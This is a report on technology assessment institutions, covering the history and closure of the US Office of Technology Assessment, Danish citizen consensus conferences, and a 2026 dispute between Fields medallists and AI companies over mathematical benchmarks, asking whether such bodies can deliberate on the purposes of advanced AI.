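# Can Technology Assessment Institutions Deliberate on the Purposes of Advanced AI?

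## What technology assessment is, and what it means to deliberate on purposes

Technology assessment is the organised study of a technology's likely effects, and of the choices it leaves open, with the aim of informing public decisions. Its practitioners advise legislatures, governments and sometimes the public on subjects such as generic drugs, energy supply and robots in health care. A European project of 2002–2003 defined it as "a scientific, interactive and communicative process" that helps to form public and political opinion on the societal aspects of science and technology, a definition many in the field still use. *Identity Shaping* (Hahn, Merz and Scherz, 2015), a short history of the field, also quotes a caution from the theorist Armin Grunwald. He wrote that assessment can supply knowledge, orientation or procedures for coping with a problem but is "neither able nor legitimized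 to solve these problems", which leaves the decision to whoever has the authority to make it.

One can ask whether a technology assessment institution would catch the dangers of advanced AI, and also whether it could deliberate on what advanced AI is for. Advanced AI here means the most capable general-purpose models and agents, and the research meant to produce their successors. The question about purpose requires some distinctions that the word "assessment" tends to blur.

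Technology assessment took shape in the United States Congress in the 1960s because legislators had to vote on large scientific programmes that the executive branch proposed, and they had few experts of their own. Senator Edward Bartlett protested in 1963 that committees too often took advice from the scientists who had conceived a programme and would spend the money. Representative Emilio Daddario, who chaired a House subcommittee on science, introduced a bill for a Technology Assessment Board in 1967, and in 1972 Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which it closed in 1995. People meant different things by the term from the start. As the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020) recounts, the National Academy of Sciences found in 1969 that some wanted to use it to protect the environment, some to measure progress towards national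 goals, and others to find civilian uses for space and defence research. Defenders of free enterprise suspected that the real aim was to hold technology back, and spoke of "technology arrestment".

### Three forms of assessment

The oldest form of technology assessment is the expert study for a legislature. A committee requests a study, analysts gather evidence and consult interested parties, and their report sets out the likely consequences of several courses of action. This is the classic kind of parliamentary technology assessment, a term that covers all assessment for a legislature, with or without citizens taking part. In Daddario's 1967 description of the model, the analyst looks for desirable, undesirable and uncertain consequences and gives the decision maker a list of options, as "an aid to, and not a substitute for, judgment". Many such bodies aim to be neutral by setting out options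 without recommending any. People in the field have long disagreed about whether such neutrality is possible, or even desirable.

In participatory technology assessment, lay citizens or affected groups deliberate and report their own judgments. The best-known method is the Danish consensus conference, in which about 15 lay people study a technology, question experts in public and write a report. *Making the invisible visible* (Lucivero, Delvenne and van Oudheusden, 2019) distinguishes two reasons for involving them. Wider discussion should produce better policy, and inclusion is worthwhile for its own sake because people in a democracy ought to have a say in how technology changes their lives. Practitioners usually hold both views, but the difference matters when money is short, because a sponsor who cares only about better reports can drop the citizens once they seem to add nothing. The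 paper also observes that organisers invite citizens for their competence in values and seldom invite them to question how the experts selected and presented the facts.

Constructive technology assessment moves the work into the design stage. Assessors bring developers together with users, firms, regulators and other interested groups so that social concerns can alter the design. The approach draws heavily on sociological research into how interests and power influence what engineers build. It also depends heavily on who takes part. In some of the workshops that Lucivero and colleagues discuss, start-up firms and regulation dominated the conversation, and the wider question of whether the technology was good got little time.

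In practice, institutions mix these forms, and many European parliamentary offices have run citizen exercises alongside their expert studies. An institution's form is therefore less useful than one might expect for predicting what it will discuss.

### Four questions

Any of these institutions can ask quite different questions about the same technology. One example is robots in nursing homes, which Hahn and colleagues mention as a typical subject.

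| Question | Asked about robots in nursing homes | Type |
|---|---|---|
| What harm may follow? | Could a robot injure residents, or leave them lonelier? | Question of risk |
| Which means best reaches a given goal? | Which robot, or which staffing plan, relieves night staff at the lowest cost? | Question of means |
| Which goals should come first? | Does relief for staff matter more than company for residents? | Question of purpose |
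| Should anyone pursue the technology at all? | Should a society hand the care of old people to machines? | Question of purpose |

Questions of risk are about the harm a technology may do and how to limit it, while questions of purpose are about which ends it should serve, which of those ends should come first, or whether to pursue the technology at all. Arguments about means can be just as heated, but everyone in them takes the goal as given.

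Much of the early thinking in Washington focused on risk and means. Daddario wanted to emphasize short-term impacts that natural science could measure. He thought changes in people's values were important but slow and hard to predict, so he proposed "present human values and political motivations" as the frame of reference. Under this approach, the analyst measures a technology against society's goals without questioning them. The way studies began also discouraged such questions, because someone who commissions a study to solve a problem has usually already chosen the goal. In 1975 the lawyer Ronald May told the American Bar Association about a survey for the National Science Foundation in which assessments that started from a problem outnumbered those that started from a new technology by about ten to one.

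Purposes did receive some attention. In 1969 President Nixon set up a National Goals Research Staff, whose tasks included estimating "what alternative sets of goals might be attainable". It published one report, in 1970. But a government can regulate a technology for decades without considering its purposes, as the United States has done with genetically modified crops. Under a 1986 framework, three agencies check for plant pests, pesticidal substances and unsafe food. In the law review article *Technology Assessment 2.0*, Lin (2011) finds even these checks thin and points out that the framework does not require anyone to consider systematically whether the crops are desirable for society.

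Citizens do raise questions of purpose when they have the chance. According to Lucivero and colleagues, lay participants discussed whether a technology was desirable and what it meant for a good life, but their discussions rarely led to action plans. Developers tended to set aside worries that nobody could quantify, such as whether a food is "natural". Lucivero and colleagues also describe how organisers can neglect these questions more subtly, by finding out whether people will accept a technology and treating the answer as if it showed that the technology deserves acceptance. A survey showing that many people would put up with nursing robots does not establish that they should have to.

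### The mathematicians' declaration

A dispute in autumn 2026 shows people arguing seriously about purpose. On 11 September, Tao and 24 other Fields Medallists objected in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026) to AI companies' use of unsolved mathematical problems as a benchmark for their models' ability. A week earlier, AI had solved one of the biggest open problems in mathematics, according to Howlett's *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* (2026) in *Scientific American*. The medallists accepted that AI can now solve major problems in many fields of mathematics.

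They objected that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding, and that mass-producing true-or-false verdicts may undermine that understanding. Famous problems, they wrote, have served as landmarks. A solution used to be a certain sign of new ideas, which other mathematicians then discussed and simplified for years until a student could learn them from a textbook.

Tao and the other signatories also listed as harms rushed announcements, uncredited earlier work, and the possible loss of the human chain that carries ideas from one mathematician to the next. Some of these have fairly obvious remedies. But even if every AI proof had flawless references, the main complaint would stand, because the companies would still be aiming at answers and the medallists at understanding. The signatories did not ask for a halt. They said that AI could enhance and accelerate genuine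 mathematical study, and their question is which goal should come first.

More than 7,200 people had signed the letter by 16 September, yet some prominent mathematicians disagreed about the goal itself. *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (Gowers, 2026) described a spectrum from mathematicians who want to solve problems and value understanding as a means to that, to those who want understanding and value problems as a way to reach it. Gowers, also a Fields medallist, did not want to tell a large part of the profession, himself included, that their temperament was wrong. Means and ends are hard to separate once and for all because people draw the line between them in different places. An assessment body that wrote "understanding" into its terms of reference as the goal would be taking a side in this disagreement.

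In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind argued that the standard of understanding has changed many times, from geometric construction to computer-assisted proof. Nguyen added that mathematicians routinely rely on theorems they do not fully understand, and that a truth can be worth having even if nobody knows why it holds. M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, agreed with the medallists that understanding is the point but thought them naïve about companies, whose goals were never likely to match those of mathematicians. Doğan also argued that universities and journals have rewarded output for decades, and that mathematicians might look at their own incentives first.

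The economist Tyler Cowen (2026) challenged a different premise in *The mathematicians rebel against AI*. The signatories had written that the outcome would depend in large part on the people in control of the technology, and Cowen replied that they had given no argument for this. His complaint is fair, and it applies well beyond mathematics. If nobody can steer a technology, there is little practical point in deliberating about where it should go.

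### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. Early on, people can change a technology fairly easily, but they know too little about its effects to say what needs changing. Later they can see the effects, but by then businesses, habits and infrastructure have grown up around it and, in the words Lin quotes from the book, "it is no longer easily controlled".

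Genetically modified crops again illustrate the late stage. By the time of Lin's article, engineered varieties made up 92% of the soybeans and 80% of the corn that American farmers planted, although only about a quarter of the public favoured introducing such organisms into the food supply. If the public had rejected them then, farmers would have had to replace most of both crops.

Some critics thought assessment was hopeless at the early stage too. At a House hearing in 1970, one academic called technology assessment "conceptually impossible" because societies are too complex for anyone to trace a technology's effects even in hindsight, and argued that the market guides innovation better than any committee. Lin concedes that full prediction is out of reach but argues that continuous, methodical evaluation can still help people anticipate and manage harm. Constructive assessment rests on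 a similar hope that assessors who work alongside designers can correct course as they learn more, before the technology becomes too hard to change.

The dilemma is usually stated as a problem about the risk of unwanted effects. Purposes are somewhat easier to debate early. People can say what they want from a technology, and what they would give up for it, before they know all its side effects, so at least part of the debate can happen while the technology is still easy to change. But technologies can change cultural norms and social relationships in unpredictable ways, as Lin notes with reference to Collingridge, and so they can change the values by which people later judge them. Nguyen makes a similar, more optimistic point in claiming that mathematical understanding evolves with the available tools. Daddario could treat present values as a fixed standard only because he kept to the short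 term.

Speed makes all of this harder. The medallists' declaration came out of about a week of discussion, and Tao regretted that there was no time for wider consultation.

### Three tests

Institutions that assess technology differ so much in form and setting that comparing them requires common criteria. This report applies the same three tests to every case.

A parliament, a ministry, a company or the participants themselves may set the question, and its wording can strongly influence the answer. A panel asked how a technology should enter the market safely will struggle to answer that it should not enter at all.

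Whether purposes were open to discussion depends on both the remit and what participants did with it. Participants may have been allowed to rank goals or reject the technology but never did so. They may also have raised such matters unasked, and the final report may have left them out.

To show that an assessment had an effect, there has to be an identifiable decision, such as a law, a budget or a research programme, that came out differently, and some reason to credit the assessment. Wide readership and warm reviews are not enough. The subject of the decision also matters, because an institution can secure new safeguards without changing the aim of a technology. With AI, the decisions closest to purpose are development priorities, meaning the choices about what research, computing power and money are used for.

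The mathematicians' campaign was not a technology assessment, but it shows how the tests work. The medallists set their own question, which was mainly about ends. It is harder to say whether the campaign met the third test. On 29 September an Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence opposed testing advanced problems on internal models that outsiders cannot use. It also wanted laboratories to disclose prompts, computing costs and failures, and to stop using mathematical results as marketing. A week later OpenAI published 372 sets of results from an internal model that had tried about 4,000 problems. The company said it had drawn on the group's advice, according to Lü Qian's *Fields Medallist Terence Tao Criticises OpenAI by Name* (2026), a report for the Chinese outlet Yicai. But the Association for Human Mathematics, in its *AHM Statement on OpenAI's October 6 Release of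 Mathematical Documents* (2026), accused OpenAI of ignoring the group's central premise, called the release of over 700 files "a demonstration of power", and urged mathematicians to stop working with the company.

By 16 October OpenAI had pledged $5 million to a mathematics foundation. Euronews' *After AI maths backlash, OpenAI pledges $5m to math foundation* (2026) presented the pledge as a response to the anger. The protest may therefore have brought in some money, and the advisory group may have had some influence on how the company published. The October release still went ahead, and its targets included high-profile open problems.

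## The US Office of Technology Assessment, 1972 to 1995

OTA is a good first case because members of Congress debated it publicly when they created it and again when they closed it, and because its own staff critically examined its reports in between. Its founders had hoped for something broader than the office Congress set up.

### The 1972 Act

When Emilio Daddario introduced the bill for OTA in April 1970, he told the House that people had to learn how to use technology well, and also "how and when not to apply it". The second part raises a question of purpose, since it includes whether to use a technology at all. *New Challenge or the Past Revisited?* (Kunkle, 1995) traces how this idea narrowed as the bill moved through Congress. Industry leaders and at least one economist attacked assessment as regulation in disguise, so Daddario and his allies began to stress the information it would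 provide. Most members were more concerned about their long-standing dependence on the executive branch for expertise, at a time when the White House was pressing them to support supersonic airliners and missile defences.

The Act that President Nixon signed in October 1972 made it OTA's basic function to provide "early indications of the probable beneficial and adverse impacts" of technology. According to the Congressional Research Service's summary of the statute, OTA was to identify impacts, work out causes and effects where possible, and identify both other technological methods of carrying out a programme and other programmes "for achieving requisite goals". It then had to estimate and compare the impacts of these alternatives.

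A requisite goal is one that somebody has already chosen. An analyst who follows the wording can say that a different programme would reach the goal with less harm, but has no duty to ask whether the goal deserves to come first. The Act therefore covered questions of risk and means, but left some room for others. The effects OTA had to study included social and political ones. Its duties also included any associated work requested by those entitled to request studies, so a committee could ask it to examine goals.

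Few members seem to have wanted that in 1972. Delbert Latta, an Ohio Republican, objected to a committee report that called OTA's board a "policymaking body", and the bill's manager, John Davis, agreed that the words were badly chosen. Marvin Esch, a Republican supporter, promised that OTA's functions were informational, "not functions of control, or even recommendation". But the Act contains no rule on recommendations, which surprised OTA's staff when they checked twenty years later.

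Members were also determined that Congress should control the office. The original bill put four members of Congress on an eleven-member board. Jack Brooks, a Texas Democrat, argued that the other seven would owe their places to the president, directly or indirectly, and proposed a board made up entirely of members of Congress. The House agreed and passed the bill by 256 votes to 118. Republicans split almost evenly, 76 in favour and 79 against, so OTA started without firm support from the party that would later close it.

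### From request to report

A board of six senators and six representatives, with equal numbers from each party, oversaw OTA. Its chair alternated between the two houses. Only the board, OTA's director in consultation with the board, or a committee chair could start a study. A committee chair could act alone or on behalf of the senior minority member or a majority of the committee. Ordinary members could not request studies. Charles Mosher, the senior Republican on Daddario's old subcommittee, explained during the 1972 debate that OTA's studies would usually be too large and comprehensive for that.

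The Office of Technology Assessment's *Policy Analysis at OTA* (1993), an internal review by five of the agency's staff, uses *Nuclear Power in an Age of Uncertainty* as one of its examples. That study took about 18 months and cost around $500,000. It starts from the observation that no American electric utility would seriously consider ordering a new reactor.

A project director ran each study with a small team, typically four people in all. Every full study had its own advisory panel of outsiders with different interests, who helped identify the main issues and commented as the work went on. For the nuclear study, the team also held three workshops, commissioned two outside studies of public acceptance, and arranged a smaller meeting at an industry conference to hear executives' views. The team described how federal and state regulators, investors, utilities, the reactor industry, critics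 of nuclear power and the public each saw the problem. It also noted what they all wanted, such as no major accidents and a convincing plan for the waste. Outside reviewers then read the drafts in several rounds.

The published report contained 15 options under four aims, which included lower capital costs and a smaller risk of accidents. The team also grouped the options into three packages by level of government intervention, from no change in policy to a moderate stimulus for new reactor orders. They considered how well the packages would work under four scenarios, which differed in how fast electricity use grew and how well the industry solved its own problems. The analysts did not choose a package, but a congressional aide could quickly see which one would suit his or her boss.

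This was a fairly typical effort. Eleven of the 18 reports in the staff review cost between $300,000 and $600,000, four cost less and three cost more. On average, the reports took 26 months and ran to 254 pages. OTA published roughly two dozen full reports a year, along with background papers, memoranda and workshop proceedings. The Congressional Research Service counts about 750 OTA products of all kinds. Congress gave OTA $2 million for its first year and $21.3 million for 1995. From 1985 it capped the permanent staff at 143, which OTA supplemented with contractors.

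### Who chose the topics

Originally, scientists and other outsiders were to watch technological developments and warn Congress about the ones that needed attention. The Act gave them a place on a Technology Assessment Advisory Council, which was separate from the panels for individual studies and had ten public members plus the heads of two congressional agencies. The council lost influence almost at once. At its first joint meeting with the board, in January 1974, council members began to discuss ideas for studies, including environmental policy. Mosher, now the board's vice-chair, warned them that Congress "would immediately rebel" at any sign that OTA was making policy.

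Kunkle recounts how, a few weeks later, the board chose OTA's first study. Senator Edward Kennedy, the board's chair, also chaired a health subcommittee, where drug manufacturers and administration experts had contradicted each other about whether companies could produce generic versions of drugs. He wanted OTA to resolve the argument. The plan had been to consult the council on all proposed topics, but the council would not meet for another month. Senator Ernest Hollings called the delay "ridiculous", and Daddario, who had become OTA's first director, said he saw no need to wait. The council's chair, the physicist Harold Brown, resigned in 1975.

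The office ran into trouble soon after. Erica Goldman read through OTA's archive for the Federation of American Scientists' *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026). She reports that by 1977 both Daddario and the Republican vice-chair of the board had resigned, Congress had reduced OTA's budget, and a *New York Times* columnist was accusing Kennedy of a takeover. Some board members had their own aides working inside OTA.

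Daddario's successor, Russell Peterson, was an environmentalist and former governor of Delaware who wanted OTA to bring outside ideas to Congress. He drew up a list of priorities for future studies. The board did not welcome this, and Peterson left after barely a year to run the National Audubon Society. In Kunkle's account, insiders regarded the next director, the physicist John Gibbons, as OTA's last chance. Gibbons took over in 1979, stayed for 14 years and surveyed the committees each year about their needs. The board stopped involving itself in hiring and choosing advisory panels.

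OTA had considerable freedom in how it answered questions but rather little in choosing them. It came closest to setting its own agenda under Peterson, and the attempt nearly ended the agency. The committees' requests, like most commissions, tended to fix the goal in advance and ask about the means. Six committees, for example, asked OTA whether the United States could reduce its carbon dioxide emissions in the near term. The analysts carefully compared about 100 technical measures and sorted them into a moderate scenario, with measures that would pay for themselves in saved fuel, and a tougher one.

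### How far the reports discussed ends

The 1993 staff review is the best evidence on whether OTA's practice went beyond its statute. Gibbons authorised it in autumn 1992. The five reviewers asked the managers of OTA's nine programmes to nominate reports with good policy analysis, and read two from each programme, 18 in all. They also consulted current and former congressional staff, former OTA project directors and ten outside experts. Because managers had picked the reports, the results describe OTA's better work, and the reviewers recognised that the sample was unrepresentative.

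Thirteen of the 18 reports started from a problem, usually one specified in the committee's letter of request, and five started from a technology. The Office of Technology Assessment reviewers thought the analysis was generally better in the problem-based reports. They suggested that current problems may be easier to grasp than future ones, but warned against reading much into such a small sample.

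The nuclear power study shows how a goal can shape a whole assessment. It started from the premise that the United States should keep its nuclear industry alive while deciding whether the benefits of nuclear power outweighed the costs. The study treated critics of the industry fairly, but all four of its aims served that premise. A reader who wanted the country to give up nuclear power could choose only the base case, in which policy stayed the same and, by OTA's own analysis, the industry would not survive. The report presented that outcome as the one to avoid.

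*Exploring the Moon and Mars* went a little further. It was OTA's response to President George H. W. Bush's proposal for a permanent base on the Moon and a human landing on Mars by 2019, at an estimated cost of $300 billion to $500 billion. One experienced analyst wrote it in about six months, on a budget of roughly $50,000. It raised the question of what society was supposed to gain from exploring space, but its three alternatives kept the destination, mostly stretching the timetable and giving more of the work to robots.

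*Ownership of Human Tissues and Cells*, from 1987, dealt with a conflict between ends. A court was deciding who owned a line of cells, the patient whose tissue it came from or the scientist who developed it. OTA's analysts explained that fairness was a reason to pay patients, but that the added cost could slow down useful medical products. They included a chapter on ethics with religious perspectives, which the reviewers said OTA often left out. But they devoted only five of the report's 168 pages to what Congress might do, and the project director admitted preparing those in a hurry.

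The clearest discussion of purposes is in *Critical Connections*, a 1990 report on communications technology. New ways of storing and sending information were breaking up the old American communications system, and the report argued that Congress had a chance to decide what should replace it. It described three visions, in which communication was a commodity, a springboard for economic growth, or part of the basic infrastructure of society, and showed which of more than 50 policy options were consistent with each.

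They also told Congress that it could not fully achieve all its goals at once. For instance, a network with the greatest possible security would not give people the greatest possible access. They wrote that if Congress could agree on "a consistent vision of communication goals", "many policy choices will follow", but they did not say which vision was best. The Office of Technology Assessment reviewers praised the report for making differences in values explicit, and found no sense that its options were recommendations.

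*Critical Connections* is good evidence that a neutral office can work on questions of purpose. An assessor can identify competing ends, work out what each would require and leave elected politicians to rank them. The Act did not prevent OTA from doing this kind of work, but OTA seldom did it. *Critical Connections* took about three years, and of the twelve reports that the reviewers describe in detail, it is the only one that organises the choices around competing ends.

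The reviewers noticed a related weakness in a few of the 18 reports, which described how to carry out a policy without giving any reason to think it worthwhile. They counted this as a lapse of objectivity, and I think most readers would agree, since an unstated goal is harder to argue with. Altogether they found lapses, mostly minor, in about seven of the reports. They advised colleagues to become more conscious of the value judgments involved in choosing methods, data and options.

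Seven of the 18 reports made open or implied recommendations, even though OTA was known for offering options without choosing among them. Many staff believed that the Act forbade recommendations, but the reviewers found no such rule in the statute or in any board policy. Former project directors disagreed about what the rule should be. One held that no OTA report could be too even-handed, while another wanted less worry about balance and more effort to be "an agent of change". Eight reports contained little or no analysis of what their options would cost or achieve. Options usually came from staff brainstorming and, in the reviewers' phrase, the "project director sitting and thinking".

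The participants in these discussions were mostly experts and representatives of organised groups. A later report for the Woodrow Wilson Center, a Washington research institute, faulted OTA for never developing a way to bring in "the informed views of laypeople". One former staff member called the charge that OTA lacked citizen participation "outrageous". Another, Fred Wood, described public participation as a bedrock principle of the office but conceded that it could fail to produce a balanced result. OTA's critics and defenders partly meant different things by participation. Wood was talking about organised stakeholders, who usually arrive with a position, and OTA had no equivalent of the Danish consensus conference.

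### What Congress did with the reports

It is harder to show that OTA changed decisions than that people respected it. The staff reviewers deliberately left legislative impact out of their assessment but mentioned some cases in passing. The most concrete is the report *Transportation of Hazardous Materials*. It found that many local firefighters and other emergency workers had no access to training for chemical spills, and it estimated the cost of adequate training. It also suggested a national licence for truck drivers, with special certification for anyone carrying hazardous cargo. Federal law required such a licence a few years later.

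That is an identifiable decision, and it matches what OTA proposed. OTA's share of the credit is less certain, because the reviewers thought the same answer was common sense. The licence was also a safeguard, and it did not change the purposes of the chemical and trucking industries. In other areas the effect came later, and the reviewers knew of several laws that showed the influence of OTA reports published about five years earlier. After the report on human tissues, however, a court ruled in 1990 and Congress apparently lost interest.

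OTA's best-known report, a 1984 paper on the Strategic Defense Initiative, led to a dispute with the Pentagon. The initiative was President Reagan's plan for a shield against ballistic missiles, and the administration disliked the paper's conclusions. Officials accused OTA of exposing defence secrets, and the Pentagon asked it to withdraw the paper. Experts from the missile defence programme and from Los Alamos National Laboratory questioned the paper's technical accuracy. Gibbons asked three analysts to review it. They commended the work and advised him not to withdraw it, and he kept it in print.

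The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, described the three analysts as unsympathetic to missile defence. In a paper of the same year, which the Congressional Research Service quotes at length, Heritage praised OTA's quality controls and said the agency performed an important function for Congress. But Heritage also charged that at least one OTA division had "placed the political goal of discrediting SDI ahead of balanced and objective analysis". In 1988, Senator Jesse Helms called OTA's work on the subject "both pernicious and distorted". Rush Holt, a physicist and former congressman, said in 2016 that OTA's analysts could see that the technology "wouldn't work as claimed, so they said so".

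Whether a missile shield would work is a question of means, but Helms took it as an attack on the goal. His reaction is understandable, because a goal that nobody can reach is hard to defend. An assessment body cannot avoid controversy about purposes just by limiting itself to technical questions.

Goldman and Kunkle draw different lessons from the episode. Goldman sees it as the test of OTA's independence and notes that by 1988 an Associated Press headline called the office a "nonpartisan player". Kunkle emphasises that OTA largely steered clear of contentious subjects afterwards. Both may be right, since OTA stood its ground when the Pentagon attacked and then had good reason not to seek another such fight.

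### The closure

Republicans won both houses of Congress in November 1994, and their leaders soon said they intended to eliminate OTA. Robert Walker, the new chair of the House Science Committee, said that if OTA survived, its studies would have to be shorter-term and more useful to the people writing the budget. The House never formally appointed its members to OTA's board in the new Congress, so half of the board was missing when the office needed defenders.

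Ron Packard, the California Republican who managed the House bill funding Congress, led the argument for closing OTA. He told the House, "I admit OTA has done a good job", but argued that other agencies could do the same work. Representative Amo Houghton proposed a compromise that would have moved most of OTA's money and analysts to the Congressional Research Service, the part of the Library of Congress that answers members' questions. Henry Hyde, a senior Republican, supported Houghton because Congress needed "an objective, scholarly source of information".

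According to a Senate committee report, the House voted to transfer OTA's functions to the Research Service. The committee rejected the plan, arguing that the two agencies worked too differently and that a merger would harm the Research Service. Senator Daniel Inouye, a Democrat, wanted to keep OTA as it was, arguing that only an agency of technical experts could do its work. Congress provided $3.6 million to close the office and transferred none of its functions. It never repealed the 1972 Act, so supporters still talk of funding OTA again as well as replacing it.

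People have explained the closure in at least six ways, and critics had been making some of these complaints for twenty years.

| Explanation | In the words of | Quotation |
|---|---|---|
| Budget cutting | Ron Packard, 1995 | "legislative rightsizing" |
| Bias | Donald Lambro, journalist, 1980 | "right in line with Kennedy's views" |
| Duplication | Ron Packard, 1995 | "They can do the same thing as OTA" |
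| Slow reports | Robert Walker, 2001 | "well after the decisions had been made" |
| Neutrality that left OTA with few defenders | Lewis Branscomb, physicist, 1994 | "risks becoming invisible" |
| Too little demand | Erica Goldman, 2026 | "Too few members ever used it" |

Budget cutting explains when Congress closed OTA, but not why it chose that agency. The new majority had promised smaller government, and Congress could show that it was starting with itself. But Inouye expected Congress to cut the budgets of its other support agencies too, and those agencies survived. Houghton's compromise would have kept OTA's function while reducing its budget from $22 million to $15 million, so Congress could have taken that option if it valued the work and only wanted to spend less on it.

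The charge of bias explains how some Republicans felt about OTA's work better than it describes the work itself. Reviewers of OTA interviewed congressional staff from both parties, and nobody complained that it consistently took either side. But only three of the 18 reports contained options for a smaller federal role, which a conservative might reasonably have disliked, and the reviewers warned that leaving out such options could look like ideology. Two years later, Republicans, who were likely to notice the omission, took control of Congress. Packard did not accuse OTA of bias in his floor speech, though, and he called its staff "good, solid professionals".

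Packard's own argument was that OTA duplicated other agencies' work, an objection as old as OTA. In the 1972 debate H. R. Gross, an Iowa Republican known for his frugality, had called the proposed board "one more boondoggling board" and asked why the General Accounting Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, could not hire a few people instead. Jim Sasser, a Democratic senator who oversaw OTA's funding, said in 1979 that colleagues kept telling him it repeated other agencies' studies. Later events count against the charge. The General Accounting Office did not try a technology assessment until 2002, and then only as a pilot project that Congress had ordered. Congress would not have needed a pilot if several agencies had already been doing OTA's work.

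Packard also complained that OTA had "increased its mission to other areas beyond science", although the Act had included social and political effects in that mission from the beginning. His complaint suggests that OTA would have had an even harder time in 1995 if it had written more reports like *Critical Connections*.

There is better evidence that OTA was slow. Its reports took an average of 26 months, two months longer than a Congress lasts. Aides told the reviewers that studies sometimes arrived after the committee had finished its bill. Committees that asked too late were partly to blame, and OTA could move faster when it had to, as it did with the Moon and Mars report. Critics were not consistent about this either, since in the early years some had complained that OTA produced too many short analyses. Slowness helps explain why many members could imagine doing without OTA, but it probably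 did not close the office by itself, because Congress had put up with it for two decades.

Kunkle, writing before the final decision, thought neutrality had trapped the office. OTA had earned its reputation by staying out of controversy and answering committees' requests, but this made it look more like the Congressional Research Service and strengthened the charge of duplication. Republicans would close OTA if it claimed a more assertive role in technology policy, but if it claimed to be only a source of timely information, they could reasonably ask why they needed a separate office.

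The argument is persuasive but incomplete, and Peterson's short tenure supports half of it. The closure is hard to attribute to neutrality alone, because Congress kept both the Congressional Research Service, which almost never makes recommendations, and the General Accounting Office, which routinely does.

Any senator or representative could ask the Research Service a question, whereas OTA worked for committee chairs. This supports Goldman's view that OTA closed for lack of demand. Her claim is complicated somewhat by the fairly broad demand among committees, since 19 House committees and 16 Senate committees had asked for assessments since 1985. But a committee's request did not mean that its ordinary members had used OTA or would miss it, and after the 1994 election all the committees had new chairs, who had not commissioned the studies then under way.

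OTA's staff did little to close this gap. Few had worked in Congress before joining, and nearly all the new project directors the reviewers interviewed wanted more contact with congressional staff. Some managers limited such contact to a few senior people. Aides typically read only a report's summary, and nearly half of the 18 reports had no index to help them find other material.

Goldman uses a test that David Cash, William Clark and colleagues at Harvard developed for scientific advice. Under this test, advice influences decisions when it is salient, credible and legitimate. Salient advice bears on a choice the decision maker faces and arrives in time. Credible advice rests on sound evidence. Legitimate advice comes from a process that the people affected can see was fair to their interests and values. Goldman judges that OTA's advice was credible and legitimate but never salient.

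Cash and his colleagues also found that most efforts to improve one of these qualities weaken the others, and OTA's procedures fit that pattern well. Panels whose members disagreed made its reports fairer, and repeated outside review made them more reliable, but both took months. Letting only committees request studies protected a small staff from hundreds of individual requests, but it also meant that most of the members who voted on OTA's budget in 1995 had never been its clients.

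## The Danish Board of Technology and its citizen conferences

The Danish Board of Technology specialised in asking ordinary people what they thought. OTA consulted organised interests but had no regular way of doing this. Denmark's Parliament, the Folketing, provided for the Board in an Act of June 1985, and from 1986 the Board assessed technologies and informed the public about them.

The Board's best-known method, the citizen conference, came from American medicine. In *Lay Citizen Deliberations*, Hendriks (2005) writes that the Danes adapted the consensus development conference, which experts in the United States had used since 1977 to assess medical technologies, by putting lay citizens at the centre. They wanted to show policymakers the social context of new technologies and to stimulate informed public debate. Parliament would still make the decisions, with the citizens as advisers.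 The Board held more than 20 of these conferences between 1987 and 2011, according to Participedia, an online catalogue of public participation.

The Danish Board also differed from OTA in who controlled it. Members of Congress held all the votes on OTA's board, whereas a Danish Act of 1995, reprinted in Folketinget's *Forslag til Lov om ophævelse af lov om Teknologirådet* (2012), barred members of Parliament from the governing board. The minister for research chose its chair and three of its ten other members. Bodies including trade unions, employers, local government, the research councils and an adult education council nominated the rest. The governing board decided what the Danish Board would study. Parliament and the government could suggest topics but not require them.

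### How a conference worked

*Reinventing Technology Assessment* (Sclove 2010) gives the fullest description of the method. Richard Sclove, an American advocate of the method, initiated its first US trial in 1997, so his account is more reliable on how it worked than on how much it achieved.

The Board first chose a topic, looking for one that concerned the public, that Parliament would soon have to deal with, and that raised ethical and scientific disputes as well as questions of policy. The toxicity of a single chemical was too narrow, and a national environmental strategy was too broad. A steering committee then oversaw the arrangements. It might include an academic scientist, an industrial researcher, a trade unionist, someone from a public interest group and a project manager from the Board.

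To find its lay panel, the Board advertised in newspapers or wrote to a random sample of 2,000 people. Those interested sent in a one-page letter about themselves and their reasons for applying. From the 100 to 200 replies, the Board picked about 15 people who roughly reflected the variety of the Danish population and had no special knowledge of the subject or stake in it. At most, the invitations were random, although Participedia describes the panellists as selected by lot. A panel might include both a garbage collector and a university graduate, but all its members had been willing to write a letter and give up several weekends.

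The panel met for a first weekend with a neutral facilitator and discussed a background paper that the Board had commissioned and the steering committee had screened. Its members also began to draft the questions they wanted answered in public. The Board used these questions to recruit experts, including specialists in ethics or social science and representatives of unions, industry and environmental groups. At a second weekend the panel read more and refined its questions. The experts then prepared short answers in plain language.

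The public conference lasted four days and was usually held in the Parliament building. On the first day each expert spoke for 20 to 30 minutes and took questions. On the second day the panel cross-examined the experts, who then left. The panel spent the rest of that day and the whole of the third writing its report, with secretarial and editing help from the Board. On the last morning the experts could correct factual errors but not comment on the substance. The panel presented its report to the press directly afterwards.

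The reports typically ran to 15 to 30 pages and set out what the panel agreed on and where its members still differed. *The Danish Consensus Conference*, a critical evaluation of the method, distinguishes consensus from both a majority vote and a negotiated compromise. The Board then publicised the panel's conclusions through leaflets, videos and local meetings. Sclove estimates that participatory exercises of this kind take between two months and a year, which is much faster than a typical OTA study.

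### Where purposes could come in

Lay people could raise questions of purpose at two points in this procedure. Their questions determined which experts the Board invited, so a panel that wanted to discuss whether a technology was right could ask for someone competent to discuss it. The panel also controlled the report, so no official or scientist could remove a passage because it strayed from the evidence into values.

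A panel in 1992 used this freedom when it considered genetically engineered animals. It worried that patents on animals would encourage people to treat them purely as objects, and that this attitude might spread to human beings. But it saw no appreciable ecological hazard in keeping engineered cows in fenced fields, and it supported freezing animal sperm and eggs to preserve biodiversity. Sclove also describes a panel, probably the same one, that deplored designing animals to withstand industrial farming but endorsed genetic engineering to help treat incurable diseases. The panel judged similar techniques by what people wanted to use them for.

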